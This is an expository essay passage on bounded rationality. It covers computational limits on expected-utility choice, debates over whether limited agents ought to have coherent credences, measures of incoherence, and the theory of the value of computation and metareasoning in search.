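Suppose an investor has to pick one asset from each of two pairs. In both pairs, one asset pays 10 if the same fair coin lands heads and the other pays 10 if it lands tails. Picking heads twice pays 20 or nothing, while picking one of each pays 10 for certain. If the investor's utility is the square root of total income, picking heads twice has an expected utility of 2.24 and picking one of each has 3.16, so the right choice from one pair depends on the choice from the other. With 30 pairs, there are over a billion possible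 portfolios. An investor who cares only about average income can choose from each pair separately.

Camara proves that this contrast is general. He considers choosers whose utility treats the separate decisions interchangeably, as an investor treats income from different assets. Polynomial time is a weak limit on computation, but if P ≠ NP, such a chooser can maximize expected utility within it only if the utility of the whole is a sum of utilities from the parts. This condition is equivalent to narrow bracketing. An investor who cares about total income must also be risk-neutral to meet it.

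Without the interchangeability assumption, and assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, some interaction between decisions is tractable. Someone choosing where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat can first plan the purchases for each possible location and then choose the location. Camara shows that methods like this work only if interactions are sparse. To measure sparsity, one links every pair of decisions that interact, then merges linked decisions or discards some until all those left are linked to each other. The largest number that can remain must grow no faster than the logarithm of the total number of decisions.

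Camara also finds that, for many goals that don't split up in this way, a tractable chooser that obeys the axioms of expected utility can't guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible result. Some tractable methods guarantee at least half, but they violate the axioms. An agent with limited computation can therefore serve its own goals better by making choices that look irrational to an observer, though whether it ought to choose that way is a further question.

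Camara's proofs use Turing machines, which are idealized computers. To apply his results to humans, who are not Turing machines, he need only assume that people can't efficiently solve problems that everyone believes to be hard. If someone could make these intractable choices, we could use their choices to solve such problems.

The experimental evidence fits his prediction but doesn't confirm his explanation. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, classified 68–78% of their subjects as narrow bracketers, depending on the experiment, and only 6–13% as people who considered their decisions together. But laboratory tasks contain few decisions, so the number of combinations can't explain this result. The narrow bracketers may have carried over a habit that makes sense for larger problems, or they may not have noticed that the decisions interacted.

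### Working out what a signal means

In Camara's model, the difficulty comes from having many options. In the August 2026 preprint *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu finds that choosing between just two actions can be intractable if the evidence is hard to interpret. For example, an investor may know exactly how a firm's condition, accounting and audit lead to its published statement, yet be unable to work out how probable that statement would be if the firm were in trouble.

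Liu fixes the possible states, the actions, the starting credences and the payoffs, and varies only the process that produces the signal. The chooser receives the signal and a complete description of the process, written as a circuit that takes the true state and some random bits as input. If P ≠ PP, some polynomial-time method chooses optimally for every such process and every possible signal if and only if one action is at least as good as every other in every state. The class PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all guest lists obey a set of rules. PP contains NP, so P ≠ PP is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP.

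A simplified version of the proof uses the party again. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Investing pays 2 if the firm is sound and 1 if it isn't, while staying out pays 1 if it is sound and 2 if it isn't. A sound firm's statement carries a seal if a randomly drawn guest list obeys the rules, and an unsound firm's statement carries a seal if a coin lands heads. An investor who sees the seal should invest if more than half of all lists obey the rules, and stay out if fewer than half do. With Ann, Bob and Cara, a quarter do, so the probability that the firm is sound is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third, and the investor should stay out. With hundreds of guests, no known method finds the right action quickly in every case. This example has only two possible signals, seal or no seal, and Liu proves that two are enough for the general result.

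Accepting less than the best payoff makes the choice easier to compute only if the investor accepts what they could get without reading the statement. Always investing earns at least half of the best possible expected payoff, whatever the signal. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method guarantees more than half after every signal. Averaged over all signals, ignoring the statement earns at least 75% of the best, and no fast method guarantees more for every process. This limit on the average requires a stronger assumption, roughly that no fast method can always tell whether two random processes produce similar outputs.

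Liu identifies one exception, when there are few possible signals. The investor can then simulate the process many times for each state and count how often each signal appears. In the example, Liu's formula shows that about 900 simulated statements for each type of firm are enough to secure 90% of the best average payoff with 95% confidence. This works because the goal is a high average payoff. Mistakes barely lower that average when the two actions are nearly equal in value or the signal is very rare, whereas an exact method has to get those cases right too.

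Liu presents these results as a justification for bounded rationality, but stresses that they concern a single method that must work for every process. Real audits and drug trials may have enough structure to make their results easy to interpret. But a firm with something to hide has a reason to make its statements hard to interpret, so hard cases may be more common than they would be by chance. Liu leaves open whether a firm could do this merely by describing the same process more obscurely.

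## Whether limits change what one ought to believe

If nobody can compute the ideal credences, perhaps nobody ought to have them. Philosophers often put the argument this way:

1. People ought to have certain credences only if they can have them.
2. No agent with limited computation can have fully coherent credences, meaning credences that obey all the axioms of probability, including the one about logical truths.
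3. So no agent with limited computation ought to have fully coherent credences.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep requiring full coherence has to reject a premise or show that "ought" or "can" changes meaning within the argument.

### Does "ought" imply "can" for beliefs?

The principle that "ought" implies "can" is plausible for actions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth is nearby. Beth can't lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to, though perhaps she ought to phone for help. In 1982 the philosopher Paul Thagard applied the same idea to reasoning, writing that principles of reasoning should not demand more than human psychology allows.

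Richard Feldman and Earl Conee rejected this in 1985. They described someone who can't form a belief that their evidence supports. The encyclopedia illustrates the case with Belinda, whose son is on trial. The evidence shows that he is guilty, but it is so disturbing that she can't assess it properly. Many people would still say that she ought to believe he is guilty. Feldman and Conee added that some teachers set a standard for an A that most of their students can't reach.

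But some people can meet each of these standards. A juror with Belinda's evidence could easily reach the right verdict, and a few students do get an A. These examples show that one person's inability doesn't settle what that person ought to believe. The encyclopedia points out that a teacher who gave an A only for proving that 0 = 1 would be completely unreasonable. Requiring full coherence isn't absurd in that way, but no human achieves it, so the examples don't establish that people ought to be fully coherent. *Resource Rationality* (Icard 2023) claims only that some of the most interesting rational "oughts" imply "can".

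### What a limited agent can do

Pettigrew's logic student couldn't reasonably be certain of the formula on first reading, but could be after ten minutes with a truth table. If "can" means "can right now", nobody ought to believe anything they haven't already worked out, which would excuse laziness. If it means "could, given unlimited time and paper", anyone can find the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of pi, so the principle excuses nobody from knowing it. Even with unlimited time and paper, logical omniscience would be impossible, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth.

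The most sensible reading is in between, and covers what someone can do with reasonable effort. Full coherence also takes more than that. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated this in 1986 with the example of checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency. A complete truth table for 140 claims has about 1.4 × 10⁴² rows, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about 4 × 10²⁵ years. Checking the beliefs two at a time would take only 9,730 comparisons, but it could miss a conflict among three or more. For example, "Ann is coming", "Bob is coming" and "at most one of them is coming" can't all be true, although any two of them can.

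Still, premise 2 is too simple, because coherent credences can be easy to find if they don't have to fit the evidence. The host in the party puzzle could pick a guest list at random, become certain of it, and give every other claim about the guests a credence of 1 if that list makes it true and 0 if it doesn't. Checking a claim against a single list is quick, and the resulting credences obey every axiom. But the host can't always quickly find coherent credences that also fit the evidence.

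This trick doesn't work for the digit of pi, where only the right answer is coherent. The bettor could become certain that the digit is 1 and satisfy the axioms if that happened to be true, but only by luck, as someone might open a safe by guessing the combination. A sensible version of premise 2, which is very hard to deny, says that limited agents can't *reliably* have coherent credences that fit their evidence.

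### Evaluating without commanding

Defenders of the ideal can accept this premise and still use coherence to evaluate beliefs. David Christensen argues that a standard of rationality doesn't have to be attainable by humans. Lyle Zynda compares coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but the specification still determines which parts are better and gives the machinist a reason to want a better lathe.

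On this view, a limited agent may fall short even if it has an excuse. A commuter whose train broke down isn't to blame for being late, but is still late. Similarly, the bettor with credence 0.5 in the digit has done nothing wrong, although an agent that knew the digit would have a better credence.

Declan Smithies goes further and argues that rationality requires logical omniscience. On his account, the logical facts justify belief in a logical truth, and reasoning only lets a person use that justification. The student would therefore have had justification for being certain before drawing up the table. This explains how the table can help without providing new evidence about the world, but it fits less well with the judgment that the student was right to be unsure at first. Smithies can reply that a student who was certain from the start would have had the right credence for no good reason.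 That reply requires a second kind of evaluation, of how people arrive at their credences.

The distinction between evaluating and commanding is enough to answer the original argument as an objection to the ideal itself. The argument works against an "ought" used to give advice or assign blame, but has much less force against one used to grade beliefs. The remaining dispute is whether the second kind of "ought" should be called a standard of rationality.

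Jennifer Carr defends ideal epistemology, the study of what agents without cognitive limits ought to believe, partly by criticizing non-ideal epistemology. Non-ideal epistemologists lower the standard for agents with little memory or processing power, but not for agents prone to delusional reasoning or to overrating their own driving, although these are cognitive limitations too. Carr doubts that anyone can justify lowering the standard for some limitations and not others.

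Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, proposes that when we evaluate someone, we should hold fixed only the limits set by their cognitive architecture, meaning the parts of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but forgetting a partner's birthday is not, and neither is using an unreliable rule when the same mind could have used a better one.

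This is a reasonable place to draw the line, and it classifies most of Carr's examples as she does. But the classification then depends on psychology. If overconfidence turned out to be a fixed feature of the human mind, Thorstad would have to accept it as a limit that lowers the standard. The architecture also doesn't determine how long an agent should think, since the same mind can do more with another hour.

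Thorstad is inclined to believe that there is only one kind of rationality and that it depends on our limits. He argues that nobody thinks there is a special sense of rational action in which people ought to lift five-ton boulders, and he questions why there should be one for thought. Yet people also evaluate outcomes without regard to anyone's strength. If Abe is pinned under a truck, it would be best if someone lifted it off him, even if nobody there can. A defender of ideal epistemology can say that coherence is best in the same sense, even for people who can't achieve it.

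### Asking less of a limited mind

Cherniak wanted a standard that people could actually meet. His minimal rationality requires an agent to take some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. The agent must also sometimes eliminate some of its inconsistencies. Cherniak thought people usually have better things to do than maintain perfect consistency. But he didn't want to drop all standards, because beliefs unconnected to an agent's actions would be useless for predicting what it would do.

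Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett doubted that we can make sense of inconsistent believers. If Albert believes something and denies one of its consequences, no possible world fits his beliefs, so it is unclear how he takes the world to be. Cherniak replied that an agent above the minimum standard of rationality is just as intelligible as an ideal one. That seems right for ordinary people, whose inconsistencies are mostly scattered and hard to notice.

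Kwame Anthony Appiah raised the opposite worry, that the minimum is too low. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who removed a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would meet it. Cherniak's theory of feasible inferences partly answers this worry, because it requires more of people when they can easily access the relevant information. Suppose someone knows that a shop closes at five on Sundays and that today is Sunday, but drives there at six. This is a clear failure if they had both facts in mind, and a smaller one if the closing time was hard to recall.

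In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman objects to the ideal because many consequences of a person's beliefs aren't worth believing, even if the person could believe them. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" and countless similar claims. Under Harman's principle of clutter avoidance, people shouldn't fill their minds with trivialities, so they have no duty to believe everything their beliefs imply. He also stressed that logic alone doesn't determine what to believe next. Someone who finds that their beliefs have an absurd consequence may do better to give up one of the beliefs than to accept the consequence.

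Clutter avoidance is a good reason not to form endless new beliefs, but it doesn't excuse conflicts among the beliefs a person already has. A defender of the axioms can read them as applying only to claims the agent has a credence about. The bettor has a credence about the digit, and the digit isn't trivial to someone who has bet money on it.

### Judging the inquiry instead of the belief

*Inquiry Under Bounds* (Thorstad, 2024) applies Simon's distinction between judging a choice and judging the process behind it to belief. According to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a blog post about the book, an inquiry is right if it promotes the most value in expectation, given the agent's evidence. The theory counts knowledge and understanding as valuable, along with things such as health and wealth. For the inquiry to be rational as well, the agent must carry it out for the reasons that make it right.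 Someone who stops checking a restaurant bill because any mistake would be tiny may be inquiring rationally, while someone who stops at the same point on a whim is not.

Suppose a commuter is asked how likely tomorrow's train is to be late, thinks of a few recent delays, and says 0.6. Asked the next morning how likely the same train is to be on time, the commuter thinks of some good journeys and again says 0.6. The two credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 rather than 1. But comparing every new estimate with every old one would take far more time than the answers are worth, so the commuter's way of forming estimates could still be the best one available.

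Thorstad evaluates processes separately from beliefs, so on his view a rational inquiry can produce an irrational belief, and the reverse. He doesn't conclude that the commuter's credences are rational. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), he blames "theorists rather than theories" for paying too much attention to the irrationality of attitudes and too little to the processes that produced them. He argues that many irrational attitudes could have been avoided only by irrational inquiry. On a stronger view, closer to Simon's, whether a belief is rational depends on whether the process that produced it was rational, which would make the commuter's credences rational.

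Thorstad's version is attractive because it applies "ought implies can" to inquiry, which is something people do, and still allows coherence to be a standard for beliefs. Its main drawback is that it sets a high standard for inquiry. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* and the exchange that follows, Z Quanbeck objects that people required to maximize value should almost never read celebrity gossip when they could be finding out how to do the most good. Most people would then be irrational inquirers, which is awkward for a theory meant to show that much apparently irrational thinking is reasonable.

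Thorstad replies that any theory requiring people to choose the best option makes it hard to know what to do, and that people can often find a good inquiry even when they can't identify the best one. Both points are true, but in making them he concedes that limited agents will regularly miss the standard. He suggests that those who find this unacceptable could treat rationality as a matter of degree.

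His separation of the two evaluations also leaves open how to judge the credences of the commuter, who has stopped thinking but is still incoherent. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 seem better than 0.9 and 0.9, but a theory of inquiry doesn't rank them, and both pairs fail a bare requirement of coherence.

### Measuring incoherence

The natural remedy is to treat coherence as a matter of degree. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares several ways to do this. One is to look for the parts of an agent's credences that are coherent, but this can't distinguish credences of 0.6 in each of two incompatible claims from credences of 0.9 in each, since in both cases each credence is coherent alone but the pair is not. Staffel prefers a measure based on losses from a Dutch book, and a matching one based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

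With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the commuter will pay 1.20 for two tickets, one worth 1 if the train is late and the other worth 1 if it isn't, and is sure to lose 0.20. If each ticket were worth 100, the loss would be 20, although the credences would be no worse. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane therefore scale the loss by the size of the bets. One of their measures divides the loss by the total stakes, which gives 0.2/2 = 0.1 for the commuter and 0.4 for someone with credences of 0.9 and 0.9.

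The nearest coherent credences to 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them also makes the commuter more accurate. A standard measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. For 0.6 and 0.6, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not the train is late. The total falls to 0.505 for 0.55 and 0.55, and to 0.50 for 0.5 and 0.5.

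The commuter therefore gains something even by going halfway. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) proves that, for suitable measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. This result is a good answer to the complaint that an ideal is irrelevant to people who can't reach it, but it doesn't show that every way of becoming less incoherent is an improvement.

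### When removing an inconsistency makes things worse

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses an agent who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but has credence 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. The best credences are obviously 0.2 and 0.8. There are other ways to remove the inconsistency, though, and they have very different results:

| Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Sure loss on two unit bets | Expected squared error |
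|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |

An agent who keeps the mistaken credence in tails and changes the correct one in heads to match it becomes perfectly coherent, but ends up further from the best credences, and the expected error rises from 0.68 to 1.04. This is an extreme case of a conflict that Thorstad (2021) describes in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, which argues that limited agents have to choose between ways of thinking that promote coherence and ways that promote accuracy.

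Even moving to the nearest coherent credences can lead to worse choices. In Konek's example, option F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while G loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The coin's real chance of heads is 0.2, so F is worth 3.8 on average and G is worth 4.6. An agent who relies on its original credence of 0.2 in heads picks G. After moving to credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, the agent values F at 3.5 and G at 2.5, so it picks F and does worse on average, although nobody can now make a Dutch book against it.

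Konek concludes that immunity to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, but the forecaster will still make better decisions. He accepts that moving to credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about the coin. Staffel offers her theory as a way to evaluate credences and doesn't claim that it determines how particular people should revise theirs. The agent with the biased coin should look at the evidence again before deciding which credence to change.

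The bettor has no further evidence about the remote digit of pi, and can't even tell which changes reduce incoherence. Raising the credence that the digit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and lowering the credence that it is 0 to 0.1, brings the bettor closer to coherence if the digit is 1 and further from it if the digit is 0. The case for staying at 0.5 has to rest on accuracy over many digits. If half of them are 1s, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an average squared error of 0.50, while credences of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.82.

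## The value of a computation: when to stop thinking and act

Computing the remote digit of pi is worthwhile for the bettor only if it costs less than 0.2, the value of knowing the digit. The statistician I. J. Good helped turn this kind of comparison into a general theory of when to think and when to act, starting with the case where information costs nothing.

### Why free information can't hurt

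In 1967 Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that an experiment has result e. An agent that waits for the result can pick the best act for each one, so it expects

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e).

An agent that chooses now has to pick a single act for all the results, so the most it can expect is

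maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e).

Waiting for the result can't be worse than acting now, because an agent that waits can still pick the same act whatever the result. It is better unless one act is best for every possible result. Savage had already made the point informally, writing that "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). Skyrms reports that Ramsey also wrote a version in the 1920s, in two unpublished manuscript pages.

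*The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) describes a traveller who has an appointment and sees two trains, either of which could be the right one. Suppose that arriving on time is worth 1, arriving late 0.6 and missing the appointment 0. Guessing is worth 0.5, and checking the timetable would raise this to 1 if it took no time. But the timetable is upstairs, and both trains will have left by the time the traveller gets back, so checking means arriving late. That is worth 0.6, which is still better than guessing. If arriving late were worth only 0.4, the traveller should guess.

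Good's proof assumes that gathering information doesn't change the options. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that the agent will respond rationally to what it learns. If someone expects a mindworm to make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, they have a good reason to refuse the experiment.

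Information can also hurt when other people react to it. Wheeler describes a game by Martin Osborne in which the two players each get a payoff of 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If one player learns the state and the other knows this, the uninformed player switches to a safe move to avoid being exploited, and the informed player then gets at most 1.5. Wheeler argues that free information can even hurt an agent acting alone, if its beliefs are ranges of probability instead of single numbers.

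The theorem also depends on how one defines expected utility. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Suppose a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the subject to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. She now offers a free look inside. Whatever the subject sees, they will then prefer to take the $1,000 as well. Looking is therefore evidence that the closed box is empty, so an evidential decision theorist will decline to look.

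### Computing as a kind of experiment

Good's theorem covers evidence that requires negligible resources, but thinking often requires more. In 1968 Good proposed that a chess program choose which lines to search by how much searching each one was expected to improve its move. He later introduced the term Type II rationality for maximizing expected utility while accounting for the resources used in deliberation. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) describe a Type II agent as one that finds the best way to use computation before it acts.

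Such an agent may hardly think at all. In another of Icard's examples, a driver heading at top speed towards a fork in the road should pick a highway without comparing the traffic on each.

The theory treats a computation like an experiment, which takes time and has a result the agent can't predict. Icard illustrates this with a case based on one in Hacking's reply to Savage, in which a scientist has to tell the authorities whether a road will be icy. Ice and no ice are equally likely. Reporting ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if wrong, while reporting no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if wrong.

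The scientist can attempt an exact calculation, which costs 2.5 and has a 40% chance of producing an answer. If it does, the answer is right 90% of the time. A simulation also costs 2.5, always produces an answer and is right 75% of the time. For a cost of 1, the scientist can first check whether the exact calculation will work.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Report ice now | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | −0.4 |
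| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Check first, then calculate exactly if possible and simulate if not | 2.35 |

The table uses Icard's inputs. His totals for the two plans involving the simulation are lower because of an arithmetic error, but checking first is still best, so spending time deciding how to calculate is worthwhile in this example.

### Where the likeness fails

Unlike an experiment, which rules out ways the world might have been, a computation only works out what already follows from settled facts. As with the digit of pi, an agent can gain from computing only if it isn't logically omniscient. Good's proof assumes ordinary coherent credences, which require logical omniscience, so it doesn't automatically apply to computations.

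Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if the agent trusts its future opinions. This means that if the agent supposes it will end up with credence 0.8 in a claim, its present credence in the claim, on that supposition, is also 0.8. Its present credence is therefore the average of the credences it expects to reach. Under this condition, the theorem holds however the agent comes to change its mind, even if it only sits and thinks. Good called a credence that changes through thinking alone a dynamic probability.

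This condition is harder to meet for thinking than for experiments, because few people know how reliable their own reflection is, whereas a scientist usually knows how reliable a thermometer is. For example, someone who gets gloomier the longer they brood shouldn't trust the opinion they will hold after an hour of brooding. Icard reports that when game programs estimate what they would gain by computing, their estimates routinely violate a version of the condition but are often close enough to improve their play.

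### Defining the value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected value of the best action after computing, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost of computing:

value = E[maxₐ EU(a | result)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost.

Suppose a player is choosing between two moves. Move A is worth 0.5. Move B looks worth 0.45, but a computation will show that it is really worth either 0.75 or 0.15, with equal chance. If the player acts now, A is the better choice. If the player computes first, there is an equal chance of switching to B for 0.75 or staying with A for 0.5, which averages 0.625. Computing therefore gains 0.125 on average, and is worth doing only if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

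The gain comes entirely from the possibility of switching moves. If A were worth 0.8, the same computation would be worthless, since neither result could make B the better move. A computation can also help by showing that the favourite is worse than it seemed. If B is worth exactly 0.45 and A is equally likely to be worth 0.7 or 0.3, finding out A's value raises the expected value of the chosen move from 0.5 to 0.575.

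Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the value of a computation, ignoring the resources it uses, is never negative, by the same argument as Good's, and also shows that a computation can provide a lot of information but be worth almost nothing. Suppose A is still worth 0.5, and one computation will reveal whether B is worth 0.501 or 0.499, which are equally likely. It provides one full bit of information but gains only 0.0005 on average. Another computation will reveal whether a third move, C, is worth 0 (99% likely) or 1 (1% likely). It provides only about 0.08 bits but gains 0.005 on average, ten times as much. Information and value coincide when the agent's task is to state probabilities and a logarithmic rule scores them, but not in most choices.

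### Looking more than one step ahead

Applying the formula to one computation at a time can miss the value of running several together. Suppose A is again worth 0.5, and B is worth 0.8 if it passes two tests and 0.1 otherwise. B has an even chance of passing each test, independently of the other, so it starts out worth 0.275. If it passes one test, its value rises to 0.45, still less than A's. Neither test alone can change the choice, so a player who evaluates them one at a time won't run either.

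Yet B passes both tests a quarter of the time, so a player who runs both and then chooses gets 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575 on average. The pair is therefore worth 0.075 before costs. A player who skips the second test if B fails the first runs only 1.5 tests on average, so testing is worthwhile if each test costs less than 0.05. If B passes the first test, the second becomes worth 0.15 before costs, twice what the pair was worth at the start.

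*Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. *Learning When to Think* (2026) states that a system that refines its answer in steps of equal cost should stop only if acting now is at least as good as the best continuation, after subtracting the cost of the next step. The system can find the best continuation by working backwards from the last possible step, as the house seller with a deadline did. But Tuisov notes that this is generally as hard as solving the original problem, which is why most practical methods look only a step or so ahead.

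### Answers that improve with time

Theories of computational difficulty usually measure how long a method takes to finish. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, objects that this measure treats an unfinished answer as worthless. A rough estimate of a probability is often good enough to act on, and may be much more useful now than an exact one later.

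Horvitz defines an answer's comprehensive value as its worth in itself minus what is lost in producing it, for example through delay. He wants methods whose comprehensive value rises with extra computation over some range, a property he calls value dominance. Value continuity means that losing a little computing time causes only a small loss of value. He also wants a system to pick the available strategy with the highest comprehensive value, which he calls bounded optimality. Russell later used that term for the best program a machine can run.

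Horvitz's example is a system that monitors an intensive-care patient with breathing trouble and has to decide on a costly treatment. It can run a slow simulation that gives a precise probability of the condition, or a faster, simplified model that gives a rougher one. Any answer loses value with delay. Horvitz draws curves of this loss, and these made-up numbers follow the same pattern. For a stable patient, answers after 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes keep 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of their value. For a patient short of oxygen, they keep 70%, 40%, 10% and 0%.

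| Minutes | Simulation, ignoring delay | Simplified model, ignoring delay | Simulation, stable patient | Simplified model, stable patient | Simulation, critical patient | Simplified model, critical patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

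For the stable patient, the system should run the simulation for four minutes and stop, although four more minutes would make the answer more precise. For the critical patient, it should use the simplified model for one minute. If it had even less time, a stored rule such as "treat if in doubt" could be best.

In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can be interrupted at any moment and whose answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Random sampling is a simple example, since the host who drew guest lists could stop after any number of them and use the estimate so far. An algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its answer after each amount of running time. Given the profile and how much is lost by waiting, one can work out when to stop.

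Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed the theory in the 1990s, partly with Stuart Russell, distinguished these interruptible procedures from contract algorithms. A contract algorithm needs to know its time limit in advance and may produce nothing if stopped early. One can make it interruptible by running it with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeping the latest answer. In the worst case, the interruption comes just before a run finishes. At just under 15 seconds, for example, the latest answer comes from the 4-second run. The agent therefore needs at most about four times as long as it would if it knew the deadline.

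Dean and Boddy also studied how to divide time among several problems, which they called deliberation scheduling. Suppose a robot has four seconds to plan a route and a delivery schedule. Successive seconds on the route add 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 to its value, and successive seconds on the schedule add 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The robot should give each second to the problem where it adds most, so the route gets one second and the schedule three, for a total of 1.15. An even split would yield 1.10. This rule works because each extra second on a problem adds less than the one before. If the problems have different deadlines, Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the latest deadline, because time after a problem's deadline can't be used for it.

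Deciding how long to think can improve results even if the decision is crude. Icard simulated agents that drew random samples from a model of their situation and then chose an action. Each sample reduced the agent's payoff by an amount that varied. Among the agents that always drew the same number of samples, those that drew two or three did best, with an average payoff of 67.4. Another agent used a fixed five-step rule to draw more samples when the deduction was small and fewer when it was large. It averaged 68.5, even with the deduction for one extra sample each time it consulted the rule. Researchers have since applied this approach to chess players' thinking times and to language models working to a deadline, as in *Late but Valuable* (2026).

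### Choosing which positions to search

Games are a good test of the theory because a program can examine only a tiny share of the possible positions. The standard method in 1989 was alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that can't affect the result. It can still spend a long time on a move that is clearly best or clearly bad. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, instead had their program examine positions in order of the estimated value of examining them.

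To make this estimate practical to compute, they treated each step of search as if it were the last before moving. A step then has value only if it could raise another move's evaluation above the current favourite's, or lower the favourite's below the runner-up's. Their program, MGSS*, estimates this value for each available step and takes the one with the highest estimate. It can estimate the value of searching a position without searching it first. Icard explains that the program can sort positions by easily detected features and learn from experience how much searching each type tends to change the evaluation.

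At the board game Othello, MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them. The advantage must therefore have come from choosing better positions to examine. Icard describes a version of the search as thirteen times more efficient than alpha-beta. But the number of positions examined doesn't include the time spent choosing them. Accounting for that time too leads to a regress of decisions about decisions, which theories of bounded optimality try to avoid.

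Russell and Wefald themselves showed that one can't generally treat each step as the last. In the example with two tests, this assumption would make the player stop before the first test. It may work in Othello because examining one more position often changes the favourite move, but this isn't guaranteed in other problems.

### Computation as a sequence of decisions

Hay and colleagues model the whole course of thinking as a single Markov decision process. The state is the list of computation results so far. In each state, the agent can perform another computation or stop and take the action that then looks best. Its total reward is the expected utility of that action minus a fixed amount c for each computation performed. A policy specifies what to do in every state, so the best policy is by definition the best way to think.

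Suppose a success is worth 1 and option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate B, and each simulated run succeeds with B's true probability but subtracts 0.005 from the agent's payoff. After one success, B is worth 0.556. An agent that looks only one step ahead then stops, because a failure on the next run would only make B equal to A, and a success would leave B ahead. Averaged over both outcomes of the first run, its net payoff is 0.523.

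The best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 runs and nets 0.532 on average. The policy has no fixed limit on the number of runs, because after every two runs the agent has a 4/9 chance of being back where it started. The chance that it is still undecided after 20 runs is about 3 in 10,000.

Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations under the best policy can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. If knowing everything relevant is worth 0.125 and each computation lowers utility by 0.01, the best policy averages at most 12.5 computations. They also proved that the best policy computes whenever looking one step ahead favours computing, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early but never too late.

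Many game programs of that period used methods designed for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds and has to balance learning about the machines against winning money now, so it makes sense to avoid machines that look bad. But a simulated move takes the same amount of computation whether it wins or loses, and only the final choice counts, so programs that use bandit methods examine unpromising moves too rarely. They also lack a rule for when to stop, because the gambler in a bandit problem never stops playing.

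In standard bandit problems with independent machines and payoffs discounted at a constant rate, it is optimal to give each machine a score based only on its own record and always pull the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such scores exist for choosing computations. In their example, a risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a steady one is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and there is a fallback of known value. Checking an option reveals its value but subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If the fallback is worth 0, checking the risky option first nets 1.05 and checking the steady one first nets 1.01. If the fallback is worth 1, checking the risky option first nets 1.14 and checking the steady one first nets 1.20. The better order depends on the fallback, so scores based on each option alone can't determine it.

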